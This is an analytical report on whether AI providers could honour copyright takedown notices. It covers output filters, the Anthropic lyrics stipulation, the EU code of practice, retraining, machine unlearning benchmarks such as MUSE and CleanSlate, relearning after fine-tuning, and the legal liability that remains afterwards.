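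Vijayavallabh proposes a stricter alternative, which is to generate several answers with the safe model alone and show the user the best one. Choosing among 64 answers can make any text at most 64 times more likely, so the typical passage remains almost impossible to produce. However, the answers can never be better than what the safe model can write. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's screening has 7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

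### Notice procedures already in use

At least one AI company has agreed to a notice procedure based on blocking. In 2023, Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over song lyrics. The two sides settled part of the dispute in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), filed on January 2 of that year. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against infringing outputs and to apply similar ones to new models.

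While the lawsuit continues, the publishers may notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are not stopping their lyrics from appearing. Anthropic must respond expeditiously, investigate, and explain in a detailed written answer when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it will not. The publishers can then go back to the court.

The stipulation avoids the problem of locating a lyric in the weights, because the publishers only have to report that the model outputs it. However, the procedure is weaker than section 512(c) because it lets Anthropic refuse, while a host that ignores a valid notice risks losing its safe harbor. The stipulation also covers a few large publishers whose lawyers are already working on the case, so it is little evidence of how a provider would handle thousands of notices from strangers.

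The European Union has a broader but less direct route. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary for model developers. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) lists measures from the code's copyright chapter, including reducing the risk of infringing outputs and naming a contact for complaints. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, signatories commit to technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training material. Rights holders can complain if a signatory does not comply with the chapter.

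Under the code, an author can complain that a company's safeguards are inadequate, but Slaughter and May's summary mentions no duty to block a particular book on request, so a complaint is not quite a takedown notice. According to the chapter's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, following the code also does not amount to complying with EU copyright law.

Ordinary notice-and-takedown already works for text that a chatbot retrieves. Many chatbots search the web or a private database and add the text they find to the prompt before answering. That text is stored in an index as a separate entry with an address, so a provider can delete the entry or stop the system from fetching it, much as a search engine removes a link. The model may still reproduce the same article from its weights, so the provider has to repeat the extraction test with search switched off.

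Even when a filter passes every test, the blocked books can remain in the weights, as later fine-tuning of commercial models has shown.

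## Removing the work from the weights

The surest way to remove a book from a model's weights is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call this the "gold standard" of machine unlearning.

Removing a work by retraining takes a complete training run and discards the effort that went into the old model. Cooper and colleagues say this is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. No provider could afford to retrain for every notice, and new notices would arrive before each run had finished. A provider could instead collect notices and leave all the reported works out of the next model it already planned to train. That would add little cost, but the old model would keep the works until its replacement was ready, and section 512(c) calls for a host to act quickly.

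### Finding every copy

Retraining without a work also requires finding every copy of it, and popular works are scattered across the training data. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched large text collections for lines from songs and books. Lyrics from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, an answer on a programming forum and a review of a sandwich. In one collection, at least 147 documents shared text with the song. Copies also spread fast. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on December 31, 2024, and a January 2025 snapshot of the web already contained all of its lyrics in matching stretches of 50 words or more.

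A developer that deletes every document matching a work can also delete older text that the work quotes. For example, about 20% of the Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched documents that predate the song, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

This scattering weakens designs meant to reduce the retraining needed to delete a work. SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. If a book is in only one of 20 shards, the developer retrains one model and keeps the other 19. However, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Modular training, as in FlexOlmo (2025), also aims to reduce retraining by keeping parts of a model separate.

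If k documents containing the work fall at random into S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ]

With 20 shards, ten documents would affect about eight shards, and 147 would affect practically all of them. A developer could put all copies of a work in the same shard, but would have to find them before training. Cooper and colleagues add that such methods need a special training procedure from the start, so developers cannot apply them to existing models such as Llama 3 405B.

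*Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) proposes saving frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive stages of training. If a source later turns out to be unauthorized, the developer returns to the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it and resumes training without it. This works well for a source that appears once, late in training. But if k copies appear at random points, the first comes on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. With 147 copies, the developer would have to repeat, on average, more than 99% of the run.

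Even careful deletion may not stop a model from producing the text. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, who found that language models can complete passages word for word even after exact matches are removed from the training data. One plausible reason is that an exact search misses near copies. Repetition can also mislead the test. Two models gave high probabilities to parts of the Weeknd's "Drive", a song released after both models, because its chorus repeats and the prompt already contained almost the same words as the answer.

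Cooper and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because he appears in photographs that people took and licensed themselves. A provider that retrains a model to remove a work therefore still has to test the new model's outputs.

### Adjusting the existing weights

Approximate unlearning changes a finished model's weights with a short additional training run. The provider assembles a forget set, which contains the text to be forgotten, and usually a retain set of text whose effects the model should keep.

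The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It raises the loss on the forget set, the text to be removed, which makes each correct next token less probable. Since the loss has no upper limit, the method can keep raising it long after the model has stopped reproducing the work. This can damage the model's other abilities, because they depend on the same weights.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid and eases off as the model moves away from them. If r is the probability of a passage under the adjusted model divided by its original probability, the loss for that passage simplifies to:

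(2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ)

The strength of the push relative to gradient ascent is 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ), where r is the passage's current probability divided by its starting probability. At the start r is 1, so the push is as strong as gradient ascent. With the common setting β = 0.1, it falls to about 18% of that strength once the passage is ten billion times less probable than at the start.

Either method can add a second objective that preserves the model's performance on the retain set. One version continues ordinary training on that set, and another penalizes changes in the model's predictions on it.

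In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich made an early attempt to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter books. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) later compared a version of Eldan and Russinovich's method with seven others in *MUSE*. That version trains a second model further on the books, compares the two models' predictions and lowers the probability of tokens that the second model favors more strongly.

MUSE has six criteria. For the rights holder, the model should not reproduce the text, be able to answer questions about its contents or show any detectable sign of having trained on it. For the provider, the model should keep its other knowledge, cope with the removal of large amounts of text and withstand a series of removal requests.

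The table shows results for a model with 7 billion weights that Lee and colleagues had trained further on the Harry Potter books and a fan wiki. The scores measure word overlap between the model's output and the original text or the correct answers. The methods had to remove the books and preserve the wiki.

| Model or method | Text of the books | Facts in the books | Facts in the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
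| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, preserving predictions | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

A score of zero is a bad sign, because even a model that never saw the books scores 14.3 on their text, since ordinary English overlaps a little. Gradient ascent and plain NPO also scored zero on the wiki, so they had ruined the model's answers to all these questions.

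The method in the last row looks much better for copyright purposes. It nearly eliminated copying and kept most of the facts. MUSE counts keeping the facts as a failure, but a copyright takedown should not remove them. On news articles, however, the same method cut the score for retained facts from 55.2 to 28.3. MUSE's version also leaves the original model's weights unchanged and only alters its predictions during generation, so it suppresses the books without removing them.

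A takedown system would receive new requests constantly. To simulate this, Lee and colleagues divided a larger set of news articles into four parts and applied gradient ascent, NPO and their variants to one part after another. The models' knowledge of the retained articles tended to decline as the requests accumulated. Each part held about 800,000 tokens, roughly the length of six novels, so the experiment does not measure the damage four small notices would cause. But a provider might receive thousands of requests, far more than the four tested.

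*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) describes O³, a method that stores its changes in small additions to the weights and uses a detector to decide when to activate them. Across seven datasets, O³ preserved more of the model's ability than the methods it was compared with. But it leaves the original weights in place, so anyone who can switch off the additions can recover the old model.

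### From a notice to a forget set

MUSE gives each method a ready-made forget set, whereas a notice only names a work. Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to test the whole process, from the request to the adjusted model. It covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts and 50 books. It uses the same 0.1% threshold for extraction as the earlier test of 200 books, but with 100 characters of prompt and 100 of continuation.

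In the main experiment, each request named 50 works that the model could partly reproduce, or 38 for one model that had memorized fewer. Jha and colleagues used three search methods to find overlapping text in training collections and turned the results into forget sets. They then applied SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO, to six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On average, extractable passages from the requested works fell by only about 21%, while those from other works fell by 23% to 26%.

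They also tried skipping the search and building the forget set from the works' own text, including the exact passages in the test. This cut extractable passages from the requested works by 99.4%, but also cut those from other works by 86.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, started with 599 extractable passages from the requested works and 11,130 from the rest, and lost nearly all of both. Its scores on six tests of general ability also fell by an average of 10.4 percentage points.

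These results depended greatly on the unlearning method. UNDIAL lowers the score that a frozen copy of the model gives each correct token in the forget set, then trains the model to imitate that copy. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set. The table gives averages for the three models on which the team tried every method.

| Forget set and method | Cut in requested works | Cut in other works | Change in general ability |
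|---|---|---|---|
| Search, SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| Search, UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| Search, RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |
| Full text, SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
| Full text, UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |
| Full text, RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |

The search rows use one of the three search methods, which ranked documents in a pretraining collection by the words they shared with the work. UNDIAL's 98.2% shows that a forget set from an ordinary search can be good enough.

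Jha and colleagues conclude that no combination was selective. That is correct by their definition, which counts lost recall of other works as damage, but a provider might not mind some of that loss. Most of the other works are pop songs, and a provider with no license to reproduce their lyrics loses little if the model can no longer recite them, and might receive fewer notices. The loss matters more for the benchmark's public-domain books, which users may want to quote and can quote lawfully, and for any lyrics the provider has licensed.

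The experiment may also make selective unlearning look harder than it is. The retain set contained only Wikipedia text, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to keep its recall of other songs. A retain set with public-domain poems and licensed lyrics might preserve that recall, though Jha and colleagues did not try this.

UNDIAL with the full text is therefore the most promising result for a provider. It is also fairly practical, because a provider that already has a copy of the work for its output filter could use it to build the same forget set. The loss of knowledge was modest. Accuracy on questions about the songs and books fell by 2.6 points, from an average of about 29%, while CoTaEval's unlearning variants lowered scores on factual questions by 30% or more.

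The 100% figure is probably too optimistic, because the forget set contained the test passages and the test counted only exact copies. A longer prompt might still extract the text, and the model might still produce near copies. Doubling the request to 100 works gave similar results on two models, but the works still arrived in one batch. Jha and colleagues did not test successive requests or whether the passages stayed unextractable after further training.

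### Whether the work stays forgotten

Providers often continue training their models, and many let customers fine-tune them. If a model has only learned to avoid reproducing a work, later training can make it reproduce the work again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues trained a model to unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage again, although the new training text did not contain it.

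Yoon and colleagues found that similar sentence structure mattered more than a shared subject in reviving information a model had been made to forget. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the forgotten authors or on questions about different authors' names, worded like the questions it was supposed to have forgotten. The similarly worded questions consistently revived more of the forgotten names. In one comparison using gradient ascent, a few training steps on these questions brought names back, while training on the other facts revived none.

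These results show that a model can pass an extraction test right after unlearning and fail it later, even when no one has tried to recover the work, so a provider would have to repeat the test after every update. They don't show how often whole passages would return, because a short name is much easier to recover than a page of a novel.

Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence structures before unlearning. This suits facts, which stay the same when the wording changes, but it may not help with a lyric, where the model has to forget the wording itself.

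Relearning also shows why Cooper and colleagues separate removal from suppression. They classify most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, even those that change the weights, because these methods make an output less likely without guaranteeing that the training data no longer influences the model. By that standard, the UNDIAL result is good evidence of suppression but weak evidence of removal.

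### Similarity without exact copying

A model can stop quoting a book and still imitate it closely. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) trained a small Llama model on translated passages from Dutch literature published before 1900, then used negative preference optimization (NPO) to make it forget some of the works. Another language model scored the outputs from 0 to 1 for similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot and setting.

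After unlearning, exact matches fell from nearly 100% to zero. Average scores for style and content fell from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.3, which Scharrenberg and Sun interpret as a lasting trace of the books. The evidence for a trace is weak in English, where the model scored about 0.2 before it saw the passages. It looks stronger in Dutch, where the earlier scores were below 0.1. But the original model received general themes as prompts, while the unlearned model received the training questions, which mentioned characters and events from the books. The more specific prompts alone could have raised the scores.

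The averages also don't show that the judge still rated some outputs as very similar to the original in characters or setting. A high similarity score does not settle whether such an output infringes copyright, which is a legal question. A takedown meant only to stop near-exact copying is much easier to test.

### Copies outside the provider's control

If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the old weights for every user at once. With an open-weight model, it can publish a corrected version, but this does not change the copies people have already downloaded or the models they have built from them. Xu and colleagues point out that an operator can change and inspect only the copies it controls, and that someone else's promise to delete a copy does not prove that they deleted it. They also cite research in which comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning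 revealed what had been removed, so the corrected version could help someone find the work in the old one.

Ordinary takedowns have a similar limit, since a video site cannot recall a clip that viewers have already saved. A rights holder could still ask websites that host the old weights to delete them. That request fits section 512(c) unusually well, because a user uploaded the file and it has a web address. But the rights holder would have to claim that the weights infringe copyright, and American courts have not decided whether they do.

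### Whether removal would end the provider's liability

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a provider that trained a model unlawfully on a work would still be liable even after perfect unlearning, because the infringement was complete when it copied the work without permission. For the sake of argument, they assume a method that makes the model's outputs statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the work. They compare the provider to a thief who returns stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but does not undo the theft. A provider that broke a website's terms of service to collect the text could also face a contract claim, regardless of what the model now outputs.

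This argument depends on the assumption that unauthorized training infringes copyright. If a court finds the training to be fair use, there is no violation at that stage to cure. The argument is also based on liability under present law, which a safe harbor would change. Section 512(c) already protects a host from damages for an infringing file it stored before any notice arrived. Congress could likewise protect a provider that trained on a work and later took it down.

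Utsunomiya and colleagues' argument about incentives is stronger. If a company can copy everything, gain an early lead in the market and delete only the works whose owners complain, it has little reason to buy licenses. The comparison with hosts is weak here because a developer chooses its own training data. Congress could limit the immunity to memorized text and outputs and leave claims over pirated downloads in place. But providers would then have less reason to accept the bargain, because they would still face some of their largest potential damages.
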